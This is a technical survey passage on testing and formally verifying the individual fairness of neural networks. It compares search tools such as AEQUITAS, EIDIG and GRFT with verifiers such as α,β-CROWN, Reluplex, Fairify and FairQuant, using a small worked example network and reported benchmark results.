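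*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) added a second phase to random sampling. Its tool, AEQUITAS, starts with a global search that samples at random until it has some discriminatory instances. A local search then picks an unprotected attribute of one of these, adds or subtracts 1, and checks whether the new instance is also discriminatory. More refined versions track which attributes and directions have produced discriminatory instances and choose them more often.

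The local search relies on robustness. If small changes to an input rarely affect a network's output, the neighbours of a discriminatory instance are probably discriminatory too. In tests on six classifiers, including decision trees, up to 70% of the inputs AEQUITAS generated were discriminatory.

*White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) then introduced ADF, which uses gradients to search for discriminatory instances. ADF groups the training data into clusters and takes starting records from each, so that the search starts in more than one region. In the global phase, it uses gradients to move records towards the decision boundary, where a change of race or sex is more likely to change the decision. Gradients also guide the local phase. ADF found 25 times as many discriminatory instances as earlier methods, in one-seventh to one-half of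 the time.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, made this more efficient with a tool named EIDIG. Its global phase uses momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier steps. Its local phase computes gradients less often. EIDIG found 19% more instances than the best previous method, and the paper reports a speed-up of 121%.

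Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) next used the network's hidden neurons to guide the search. Their method, *NeuronFair*, runs pairs of records that differ only in a protected attribute through the network and measures how much each hidden neuron's value changes. It selects the layer that reacts most and labels that layer's most reactive neurons "biased". The search then follows the gradient of a loss computed from those neurons, plus a few randomly chosen ones for variety. Because a hidden layer is closer to the input than the output is, the gradient passes through fewer layers and is less likely to vanish.

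Every step changes unprotected attributes by whole units, which avoids the 2.8769 problem. A series of steps can still leave the valid range (Zheng and colleagues mention an age of 150), so the tool cuts such values back to the nearest limit. These are some of the counts they reported for the four tools:

| Dataset and protected attribute | AEQUITAS | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
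| Census, gender | 1,995 | 33,365 | 57,386 | 122,370 |
| Census, age | 24,495 | 188,057 | 251,156 | 358,201 |
| Bank, age | 10,138 | 167,361 | 197,341 | 302,821 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 658 | 12,335 | 13,451 | 11,232 |

NeuronFair did worse than EIDIG on COMPAS. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the cause was the one-hot coding, which spreads each record across 400 input features, most of them zero. NeuronFair did better elsewhere, largely because it generated more inputs. On census data with gender protected, it found twice as many discriminatory inputs as EIDIG, mainly because it generated twice as many inputs in total. The share that were discriminatory was 28% for NeuronFair and 27% for EIDIG.

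Zheng and colleagues also applied their method to face detectors. Because an image has no input for gender, they trained a separate gender classifier and used a single-step gradient attack to alter the image until that classifier's output changed. It is doubtful whether this tests fairness, because the altered image can look the same as the original to a human viewer, in which case the person's apparent gender has not changed.

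### Why starting points matter

The early counts do not carry over well from one study to another. Quan and colleagues reran EIDIG and NeuronFair on their own census network, with gender as the protected attribute. EIDIG found 57,130 instances, almost the same as before. NeuronFair, which had previously found more than EIDIG, found 22,366, less than a fifth of its earlier total. The networks and settings were not identical, so either could explain the difference.

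The same study tested how to divide a fixed budget of 100,000 local steps. EIDIG found 15,438 discriminatory instances when it took 1,000 steps from each of 100 starting instances, and 24,834 when it took 200 steps from each of 500. ADF and NeuronFair improved by similar proportions. The usual practice had been to search at length around a few starting instances.

*Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022) had earlier found similar results when comparing three ways of choosing 1,000 starting records. On average, 4.1% of randomly chosen records led to a discriminatory instance, compared with 11.2% of those chosen by clustering and 41.5% of those chosen by the paper's own method. With the better starting records, AEQUITAS found an average of 3,225 discriminatory instances instead of 123, close to the 3,621 that ADF found without them.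 Much of the apparent advantage of using gradients therefore came from where the search began.

Quan and colleagues built their tool, GRFT, around this finding. It needs only the network's outputs and uses a genetic algorithm for the global phase:

1. Make 100 variants of a starting record by changing unprotected attributes by up to five units.
2. Score each variant by how much the network's output changes when the protected attributes change.
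3. Combine attribute values from pairs of high-scoring variants, then change a few of them at random.
4. Repeat until some variants are discriminatory instances, or the limit on rounds is reached.

The local phase then adds or subtracts 1 at random, much as the simplest version of AEQUITAS did in 2018.

On ordinarily trained networks, GRFT found an average of 358,843 discriminatory instances in 68 seconds, while EIDIG, the best of the older tools, found 145,420 in about 11,457 seconds. The paper's results table contains two exceptions to the claim in its text that GRFT was ahead on every dataset and combination of attributes. On the bank data, GRFT found 138,389 instances against EIDIG's 257,761, and on census data with age and race protected, it found 285,600 against 324,551.

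Gradients still helped in the local phase when time did not matter. In a smaller test, GRFT found 13,079 instances in 1.8 seconds. With EIDIG's local search in place of its random one, it found 23,039 but took 706 seconds. GRFT is fast partly because it runs many records through the network at once, which is hard to do with the gradient-based tools.

CausalFT, by Du and Chen, is an add-on for existing search methods. It uses the training data to estimate which unprotected attribute depends most on the protected one, as marital status might depend on age. It then keeps those two attributes varied while the search changes the rest. CausalFT improved the underlying method in 1,209 of 1,296 cases, by up to 420 additional instances. However, its definition of discrimination lets both attributes differ within a pair, so a married person of 50 and a single person of 25 could count as a violation.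 The strict definition would not allow this.

Newer tools still use gradients. *MAFT* (2024) adapted the gradient search for networks whose internals are hidden. It estimates each gradient from outputs alone, by changing an input slightly and measuring the effect. In the example network, moving x1 from 4 to 4.1 lowers y from 0.2 to 0.18, which gives the gradient of −0.2. *FairLint-DL* (2026) builds on the series of methods from ADF to NeuronFair and brings them into the code editor, so that developers can find discriminatory instances early.

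All these tools are compared by the number of instances they find, which is a poor measure of how much a tester has learned because a local search can produce thousands of near-copies of one case. *Latent Imitator* (2023) adds the objection that many generated records are unlike real data and so unlikely to occur in practice.

### Where the search gets stuck

Flat gradients are the most basic obstacle, and they occur in the example network. Suppose the protected attribute x1 can only be 2 or 5, and the search varies x2. At x2 = 0, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which are both positive decisions. At x2 = 1, they are 0.2 and −0.1, so the decisions differ, which is a violation.

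A gradient search that starts at x2 = 0 will not find a value of x2 that makes the output for x1 = 5 negative. Changing x2 raises one hidden neuron and lowers the other by the same amount, so the output stays at exactly 0 from x2 = −5/6 to x2 = 5/6. Beyond those points, one neuron has reached zero and the output turns negative. The search therefore has no slope to follow unless it starts outside the flat stretch, where every point is already a violation. Random sampling works better because violations take up a sixth of the range, so ten random values of x2 include at least one violation with a probability of about 84%.

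Gradients can also shrink as they pass back through the layers of a deep network. Huang and colleagues list vanishing gradients and local optima as weaknesses of both ADF and EIDIG. Zheng and colleagues add that where gradients are small, the instances a search finds tend to be very similar.

The problem gets worse as networks get fairer. Quan and colleagues retrained their networks on extra copies of each record, with the protected attributes changed and the correct answer kept. On these networks, EIDIG's average fell from 145,420 instances to 840, while GRFT still found 7,217. They suggest that fairer networks have smoother gradients, which give less guidance. A developer who used only EIDIG to check such a repair would have overestimated its success.

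Adding more starting points helps only if the search can reach a violation from at least one of them. When violations are rare, random draws and the training data may not include such a point. Akash and colleagues therefore get new starting points from a constraint solver, which can find a violation in a flat region because it uses the network's equations and doesn't need a gradient.

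## Proving that a region contains no violation

A verifier checks whole ranges of values at once, whereas a search tries one input at a time. If the verifier proves that the output is at least 0 throughout a region, every decision there is positive, so no two inputs from the region can get different decisions.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. Suppose a neuron computes z = b + w[1]·v[1] + … + w[n]·v[n], where b is its bias and each value v[i] from the previous layer lies between l[i] and u[i]. To find the lowest possible z, the verifier takes the low end of v[i] wherever the weight is positive and the high end wherever it is negative. For the highest possible z, it does the reverse:

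lower bound = b + Σ (max(0, w[i])·l[i] + min(0, w[i])·u[i])

upper bound = b + Σ (max(0, w[i])·u[i] + min(0, w[i])·l[i])

A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with 0. Ma and colleagues apply these formulas to the example network, with these results:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 8 |
| x2 | −1 | 1 |
| z1 = x1 + 6·x2 | −6 | 14 |
| z2 = x1 − 6·x2 | −6 | 14 |
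| h1 = ReLU(z1) | 0 | 14 |
| h2 = ReLU(z2) | 0 | 14 |
| y = 1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2 | −1.8 | 1 |

The output's true minimum is −0.6, at x1 = 8. A value of −1.8 would require both hidden neurons to equal 14 at the same time. But h1 reaches 14 only at (8, 1), where h2 is 2, and h2 reaches 14 only at (8, −1), where h1 is 2. The two hidden values never add up to more than 16, but adding their intervals gives an upper bound of 28 because this ignores that both neurons depend on the same x2.

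The method takes little more computation than running the network twice. In deep networks, however, the error grows because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### Straight-line bounds

The verifier can keep track of shared inputs by carrying formulas forward instead of bare numbers. In the formula z1 + z2 = 2·x1, for example, x2 cancels out. The difficulty is the ReLU, whose graph has a kink at 0. If the range of z lies entirely on one side of 0, the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace it with h = z or h = 0 without any error. If the range runs from a negative l to a positive u, the neuron is unstable. The verifier then encloses the graph in a triangle, known as the triangle relaxation:

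h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The last condition is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph.

Two closely related methods, CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), simplify this further by using one lower line and one upper line for each neuron. CROWN works backwards from the output. For a lower bound on y in the example network, the steps are:

1. Write the output in terms of the last hidden layer: y = 1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2.
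2. Replace each h with a line. Both coefficients are negative, so a large h makes y small, and the upper line is the safe choice. With l = −6 and u = 14, that line is 0.7·z + 4.2, which gives y ≥ 0.16 − 0.07·z1 − 0.07·z2.
3. Substitute the formulas for z1 and z2, which gives y ≥ 0.16 − 0.14·x1. In a deeper network, repeat steps 2 and 3 until only inputs remain.
4. Insert the worst input value, x1 = 8, which gives y ≥ −0.96.

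This is much closer to the true −0.6 than the interval bound of −1.8.

The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, because h ≥ α·z holds throughout that range. The choice of slope can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the aim is to prove that every decision is negative when x1 is between 5.5 and 8. With α = 0, the bound is only y ≤ 1. With α = 1, it is y ≤ 1 − 0.2·x1, which is at most −0.1, and this completes the proof. A later version, α-CROWN, chooses the slopes by gradient ascent. Every α in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so the result is still sound if the optimisation stops early, though the bound may be looser.

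Other tools use zonotopes, which describe each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here x1 = 4 + 4·e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = 4 + 4·e1 + 6·e2 and z2 = 4 + 4·e1 − 6·e2. The e2 terms cancel in the sum, and the standard zonotope treatment of ReLU also gives −0.96.

### Branch and bound

Tighter bounds are not always enough. For x1 between 0 and 3, the true minimum is 0.1, but straight-line bounds raise the earlier lower bound of −0.8 only to −0.08, so the answer is still "unknown".

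Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into smaller ones and computing a new bound for each. Smaller ranges leave less room for combinations that cannot occur. With interval bounds and splits on x2, the calculation goes as follows:

| Range of x2 | Largest h1 | Largest h2 | Lower bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 9 | 9 | −0.8 | Split at 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 3 | 9 | −0.2 | Split at −0.5 |
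| 0 to 1 | 9 | 3 | −0.2 | Split at 0.5 |
| −1 to −0.5 | 0 | 9 | 0.1 | Proved |
| −0.5 to 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.1 | Proved |
| 0 to 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 0.1 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 | Proved |

The four final pieces cover the whole region, so the answer is UNSAT. With straight-line bounds, the split at 0 is enough, because the bound on each half is exactly 0 and an output of 0 still counts as a positive decision. A careful tool would require a wider margin to allow for rounding. More precise bounds take longer to compute but require fewer pieces, and designing a verifier is largely a matter of balancing the time spent on each piece against the number of pieces.

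*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general form of this idea from the verification of ordinary software. When an approximate model produces a counterexample, the verifier checks whether the real system behaves that way. If not, it refines the model and tries again. The impossible combination h1 = h2 = 9 is one such false counterexample, and the split at 0 rules it out.

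Splitting inputs works well when a network has few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. A small colour image has 3,072, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2^3072 pieces. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, one of the leading tools, splits inputs on small problems but switches to splitting neurons on larger ReLU networks. Splitting a neuron means treating "z ≥ 0" and "z ≤ 0" as separate cases, where z is the input to the neuron's ReLU, so that the ReLU is a straight line in each case.

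Neuron splitting can also finish a proof that input splitting never would. If x1 runs from 0 to 5 and x2 from −5/6 to 5/6, the lowest output is exactly 0, so every decision is positive. But any piece that includes x1 = 5 and covers a width d of x2 has an interval bound of −0.6·d, which is negative however small d is. If the verifier splits the two neurons instead, the output in each case is an exact linear formula whose minimum is never below 0.

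Splitting on a neuron adds a condition on the inputs, and ignoring that condition weakens the bound. For example, suppose x1 can take any value in its full range, from 0 to 8, and neuron 1 is inactive, so x1 + 6·x2 ≤ 0. Then x2 cannot be positive, neuron 2 is active, and y = 1 − 0.1·x1 + 0.6·x2. If we ignore the condition and minimise this formula over all permitted values of x1 and x2, we get −0.4, at (8, −1). But that point is outside this case, because x1 + 6·x2 equals 2 there.

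β-CROWN makes use of the condition. Since x1 + 6·x2 is never positive in this case, adding β·(x1 + 6·x2) to the formula, with β ≥ 0, can only lower it, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.1, the x1 terms cancel and the formula becomes 1 + 1.2·x2, which is at least −0.2. This is the true minimum for the case, reached at (6, −1). The tool α,β-CROWN tunes α and β by optimisation and processes the work on a graphics card.

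### Exact encodings

Exact methods describe every ReLU without any approximation and give the result to a general solver. In mixed-integer programming, some variables may take only whole-number values. Each unstable neuron gets an extra variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, together with four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the constraints force h = z. If a = 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The solver then minimises y over the allowed inputs. It usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the four constraints back into the triangle relaxation. For x1 between 0 and 3, it would start from the same −0.08 and reach the exact answer, 0.1, by fixing each a at 0 or 1. The bounds l and u appear in the constraints, so tighter bounds bring the starting value closer to the exact minimum. α,β-CROWN uses this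 encoding on smaller networks, with bounds computed by α-CROWN.

SMT solvers express each ReLU as a choice between two cases: z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. A standard solver picks a case for every neuron and uses the simplex algorithm to solve the remaining linear constraints. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this does not scale to large networks, because the solver may try every combination of cases.

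*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver that puts off these choices for as long as possible. It treats the input z and output h of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. A simplified run on the example network, with x1 between 0 and 3, shows the idea. The solver looks for a negative output, which requires h1 + h2 to exceed 10:

1. It satisfies the linear constraints with x1 = 3, x2 = 1, z1 = 9, z2 = −3, h1 = 9 and h2 = 1.5, so y = −0.05. But ReLU(−3) is 0, not 1.5.
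2. It corrects h2 to 0. Now y = 0.1, which is no longer negative. Raising h1 above 10 would fix that, but z1 cannot exceed 9, so h1 and z1 would disagree.
3. After repeated repairs fail, it splits on neuron 2. If z2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and h1 is at most 9, which is too small.
4. If z2 ≥ 0, it splits on neuron 1. With z1 ≥ 0, the sum h1 + h2 equals 2·x1, which is at most 6. With z1 ≤ 0, it is at most 9. No case works, so the answer is UNSAT.

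*Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends Reluplex to image networks, notes that many ReLUs never need to be split, which makes the approach practical. Reluplex could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen verifiers, including Reluplex's successor, Marabou.

Exact solving and branch and bound overlap. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a form of branch and bound, and notes that Reluplex apparently has no rule for choosing which subproblem to solve first. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, combines the two approaches. It uses bounds to show that a combination of neuron cases is impossible, then records the conflict as a new constraint, as SAT solvers do, so that it does not explore the same conflict again.

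### Why the worst case is exponential

The example network has two unstable neurons when x1 is between 0 and 8, and so four cases:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1 − 0.2·x1 |
| Active | Inactive | 1 − 0.1·x1 − 0.6·x2 |
| Inactive | Active | 1 − 0.1·x1 + 0.6·x2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 1 |

The last case covers only the point (0, 0), where both neurons are at 0. In general, n unstable neurons allow up to 2^n cases, and stable neurons add none. If x1 is between 6 and 8, both neurons are stable, and the output is 1 − 0.2·x1.

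An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, which would mean about 2 × 10^90 cases if they were all unstable. Many of these cases are impossible, and good bounds eliminate large groups of others at once. Still, probably no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in cases for every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every such network could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

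The proof encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT as a network. The problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds, where a clause is a condition such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such neuron for every clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, so that output reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds.

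The inputs could still take values such as 0.5, so a second output has to detect these. For a single variable x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2·x − 1) is 0 at 0 and 1, and positive everywhere in between. The second output is the sum of this expression over all the variables, so it is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

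The yearly verification competition includes networks of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues describe 100 of them, built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles have a solution. In 2026, four tools answered all 100 correctly. NP-completeness concerns the hardest possible cases, and ordinary SAT solvers also solve puzzles of this size easily.

How hard a property is to prove depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on what the network computes. Another competition benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

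### How far the tools reach

The 2025 competition evaluated seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2026 competition, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon on July 24, had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark earns 100 points, so the maximum score rose from 1,600 to 2,400. These are the top six tools of 2026:

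| Tool | Main method | 2025 place and score | 2026 place and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Straight-line bounds, branch and bound | 1st, 1,566.9 | 1st, 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture of bounds, exact solving, branch and bound | – | 2nd, 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 3rd, 1,228.4 | 3rd, 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Bounds with SAT-style learning | 2nd, 1,430.2 | 4th, 1,725.5 |
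| NNV | Star sets (sets defined by linear constraints) | 5th, 796.4 | 5th, 1,149.5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting of inputs and neurons | 4th, 987.2 | 6th, 1,055.5 |

NeuralSAT would have stayed in the top three without penalties for wrong answers. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second. It is largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used to create it over two months. Vibecheck decided 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, and α,β-CROWN decided 3,164.

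The benchmarks cover image classification, aircraft collision avoidance, control of drones, power grids, database indexes, malware detection and sentence classification. Their networks range from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. The results of α,β-CROWN on some of them in 2026 show how weakly size predicts difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
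|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

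VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of them allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable. By contrast, PyRAT proved none of the 68 true properties of the 275-parameter drone controller.

The type of network also matters. Vision transformers use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, so the benchmark's creators had to make its transformers unusually small, with two or three layers. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the creators had removed the images with known violations, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether such proofs are correct. The traffic-sign networks reduce many internal values to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any property of them.

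Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu properties. When researchers first verified them, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186 problems under a limit of 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds.

Much of this comes from branching. The competition included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting. It proved 54 properties on ACAS Xu, where α,β-CROWN proved 139, and 161 on sentence classification, where α,β-CROWN proved 418. It found all 662 violations in the sentence benchmark, so only the proofs there needed stronger methods. On the malware benchmark, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, which suggests that this benchmark has become too easy to separate good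 tools from basic ones.

These figures are not representative of ordinary networks. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN can already verify, which makes the task harder. On the other hand, many of the networks were trained specifically to resist attacks or to make proofs easier.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six image networks trained for provable robustness. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. These are the two networks for CIFAR-10 images with pixel changes of up to 2/255:

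| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network is worse by the usual measure, the share of images for which a network is both correct and provably robust. But if all the undecided images turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.61%, against 72.62% for the other network. The comparison may therefore reflect the verifier's limits as much as the networks' quality. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems timed out.

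Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB can express properties over two runs or two networks, which are a recent addition. Two ACAS Xu benchmarks in the 2026 extended track exist only in this version. α,β-CROWN decided all 100 of their problems, PyRAT 90 and Vibecheck 88. None of the 30 benchmarks in either track tests individual fairness, so the rankings do not show which tool is best at proving it.

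## Proving individual fairness over the whole input space

Individual fairness is harder to verify than robustness around one image because both inputs being compared can vary. Enlarging a robustness tool's permitted change to cover the whole domain does not solve this. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) points out that the tool would then have to prove that every applicant gets the same decision, which is false for any useful network.

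Kim and colleagues avoided this by merging two copies of the network, one for each value of the protected attribute, and passing the result to α,β-CROWN. The tool found violations within seconds and stopped, since a single violation is enough to answer SAT. That answer is correct, but it would be the same whether the network discriminated against one person in a billion or one in two.

Checking around every training record is not a substitute either. Khedr and Shoukry trained four networks on census data to be fair in the neighbourhood of each training record, using a different tolerance δ for each. They then verified each network both around the data and over the whole input space:

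| δ | Certified around training records | Certified over the whole input space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 65.98% |
| 0.05 | 81.42% | 6.40% |
| 0.07 | 100% | 57.39% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 66.35% |

The last column gives the share of pieces of the input space, not of people, so the two columns are not on the same scale. Still, two networks had no violations near any training record but many further away.

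### How Fairify divides the problem

Fairify, the verifier Biswas and Rajan introduced in 2022, relies on Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, for the final decision. Fairify itself mostly reduces the problem to a size Z3 can solve.

It first removes the final sigmoid and compares the signs of the raw outputs, as described earlier. For a softmax (the equivalent of a sigmoid for several outputs) with two labels, it checks which output is larger in each copy.

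Fairify next partitions the input space. The user sets a maximum size, and Fairify splits every attribute with a wider range into pieces of about that size. Each combination of pieces is a region with its own query. With a maximum of 100 for the bank and German credit data and 10 for the census data, this produced 510, 201 and 16,000 regions, respectively. Fairify shuffles the regions so that a run that ends early has still checked different parts of the space. A violation in any region disproves fairness for the whole space, but proving fairness requires UNSAT from every region.

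The protected attribute's range must not be split, because the two members of a pair could then fall in different regions and the check would miss them. Biswas and Rajan's published algorithm exempts only attributes with a tolerance from splitting. This does not affect their main census results, where the protected attribute is race, because race has five codes and is not split under the limit of 10.

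More neurons are stable in a small region, so Fairify can prune the network there. It runs interval bound propagation on each region, deletes the neurons that are always inactive and drops the ReLU from those that are always active. For each neuron that still looks unstable, it uses Z3 to check whether the neuron can ever be active, given the ranges of the previous layer.

Biswas and Rajan expect the Z3 check to find inactive neurons that interval arithmetic misses. It can't if both checks use the same ranges, because interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of a single weighted sum.

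One region of the example network's input space has x1 from 0 to 3 and x2 from 0.5 to 1. In this region, the second neuron's input, x1 − 6·x2, is never above 0, so the neuron always outputs 0 and can be removed. The first neuron's input, x1 + 6·x2, is at least 3, so its ReLU never changes the input and can also be removed. This leaves y = 1 − 0.1·(x1 + 6·x2), with no cases left to split. The pruning is sound because the smaller network gives the same output as the original for every input in the region.

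Z3 then has 100 seconds to search the pruned network for a violation. In one region of the census input space, covering people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week, pruning removed 86% of the neurons. Z3 took 21 seconds to find two records of people aged 89 who work 59 hours a week that differed only in race and received different predictions.

### What heuristic pruning certifies

If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify prunes again, this time without proving that the neurons it removes are always inactive. It runs 1,000 random inputs through the network and lists the neurons that were never active. It deletes those whose recorded values are small compared with the values of active neurons in the same layer, then runs Z3 for up to another 100 seconds.

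A neuron that is active for one input in a thousand has a 37% chance of staying inactive through 1,000 random inputs. Deleting it changes the network's output for the inputs that do activate it, and one of those could belong to a discriminatory pair. An UNSAT answer at this stage therefore proves fairness only for the pruned network. The developer can check a SAT answer by running the two records through the original network to see whether the decisions differ.

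Biswas and Rajan's solution is to deploy the pruned network. They measured no loss of accuracy from the pruning. But each region has its own pruned copy, so the deployed system would need to look up the right copy for each applicant.

In the main results, Fairify settled 2,886 of the 3,020 regions it reached. It settled only 48 of those by heuristic pruning, which it tried on 182 regions.

### Twenty-five networks and no certificate

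Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, trained on the bank, German credit and census data. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share their work, and the rest from earlier research. They gave Fairify 30 minutes to check each network.

Fairify found violations in 19 of the 25 and could not decide the other six, so it certified none as fair. Z3 alone, given the original networks and 30 hours for each, settled only one. Partitioning the inputs without pruning the networks did no better, so the improvement came from pruning.

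A network's size was a poor guide to how hard it was to verify. Fairify found a violation in a bank network with 318 neurons, where sound pruning removed 91% of the neurons on average, but it reached no answer in any region of a census network with 40 neurons, where pruning removed 11%. The census network has six layers, and interval bounds get looser with every layer.

With an hour per network, longer limits for Z3 and smaller regions, Fairify found violations in three of the remaining six networks. For each set of queries on the relaxed and targeted variants of fairness described earlier, it settled 21 or 22 of the 25 networks, again always by finding a violation. One of these queries treated two people as similar whatever their marital status, and another covered only people with a bachelor's degree or doctorate.

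The lack of certificates reflects unfairness in the networks more than weakness in the verifier. Kim and colleagues later found violations in all 25 networks, including the three that Fairify never settled, although they treated gender rather than race as the protected attribute in the census networks, and age rather than sex in the German ones. A verifier cannot certify an unfair network, so it is more useful to ask how much of the input space the unfairness affects.

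### From a yes or no to a percentage

Libra, which Caterina Urban and colleagues published in 2020, was an early attempt to answer this. It uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole sets of inputs and keeps each set slightly too large so that nothing is left out. Libra works backwards from each possible decision to the set of inputs that could lead to it, then ignores the protected attribute. If the sets for two decisions do not overlap, nobody's decision depends on the protected attribute. If they do overlap, there may be discrimination, or the sets may be too large, so Libra cannot produce an actual pair of people who are treated differently. It is also slow, taking several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons, according to Kim and colleagues.

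In *DeepGemini*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues replaced the oversized sets with exact solving. They build a dual network and give it to the solver Marabou. If Marabou proves a region fair, the region's size counts towards a fairness score. If Marabou finds a violation or runs out of time, DeepGemini saves any violation, splits the region in two and puts the halves at the back of the queue. The score never falls and never exceeds the share of the input space that is actually fair, so the user can stop at any time with a valid lower bound.

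They tried several rules for choosing which attribute to cut, including two that estimate which attribute matters most to the output. No rule was best in every case, and they recommend trying random cuts first. On COMPAS networks with five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each, DeepGemini reached an average score of 51.48% in 30 minutes. Libra spent most of its time on preparatory analysis and reached 26.79%.

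Another of their experiments did produce certificates, because it asked narrower questions. Is a credit network biased by age among people who have a house? Is a reoffending network biased by race among women under 25? Xie and colleagues trained 30 networks on each of four datasets, two of them altered to contain bias and two altered to be fair:

| Training data | Networks with a violation | Networks certified fair |
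|---|---|---|
| German credit, biased | 26 | 4 |
| German credit, fair | 11 | 19 |
| COMPAS, biased | 28 | 2 |
| COMPAS, fair | 6 | 24 |

Fair data helped a great deal, but 17 of the 60 networks trained on it still discriminated within the group in question. Cleaning the data therefore does not replace checking the network.

### FairQuant's two passes

FairQuant, the tool by Kim and colleagues, gives up exact solving for speed. For each region, it computes bounds on the output twice, once for each value of the protected attribute. It keeps the bounds as formulas in the inputs, as in the straight-line methods described earlier. If both output ranges lie on the same side of 0, everyone in the region gets the same decision and FairQuant certifies the region. If they lie on opposite sides, every person in the region is a discriminatory instance and FairQuant marks the region as falsified. Otherwise,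 it halves the region along the attribute with the most influence, which it estimates as the attribute's gradient times its range.

Suppose the protected attribute x1 in the example network can only be 2 or 4.5, while x2 runs from −1 to 1. Positive and negative values of x2 give mirror-image results, so the table shows only the positive half, after a few cuts:

| Range of x2 | Output if x1 = 2 | Output if x1 = 4.5 | Result |
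|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | Certified |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.1 | Certified |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.275 to 0.35 | 0.025 to 0.1 | Certified |
| 0.875 to 0.9375 | 0.2375 to 0.275 | −0.0125 to 0.025 | Undecided |
| 0.9375 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.2375 | −0.05 to −0.0125 | Falsified |

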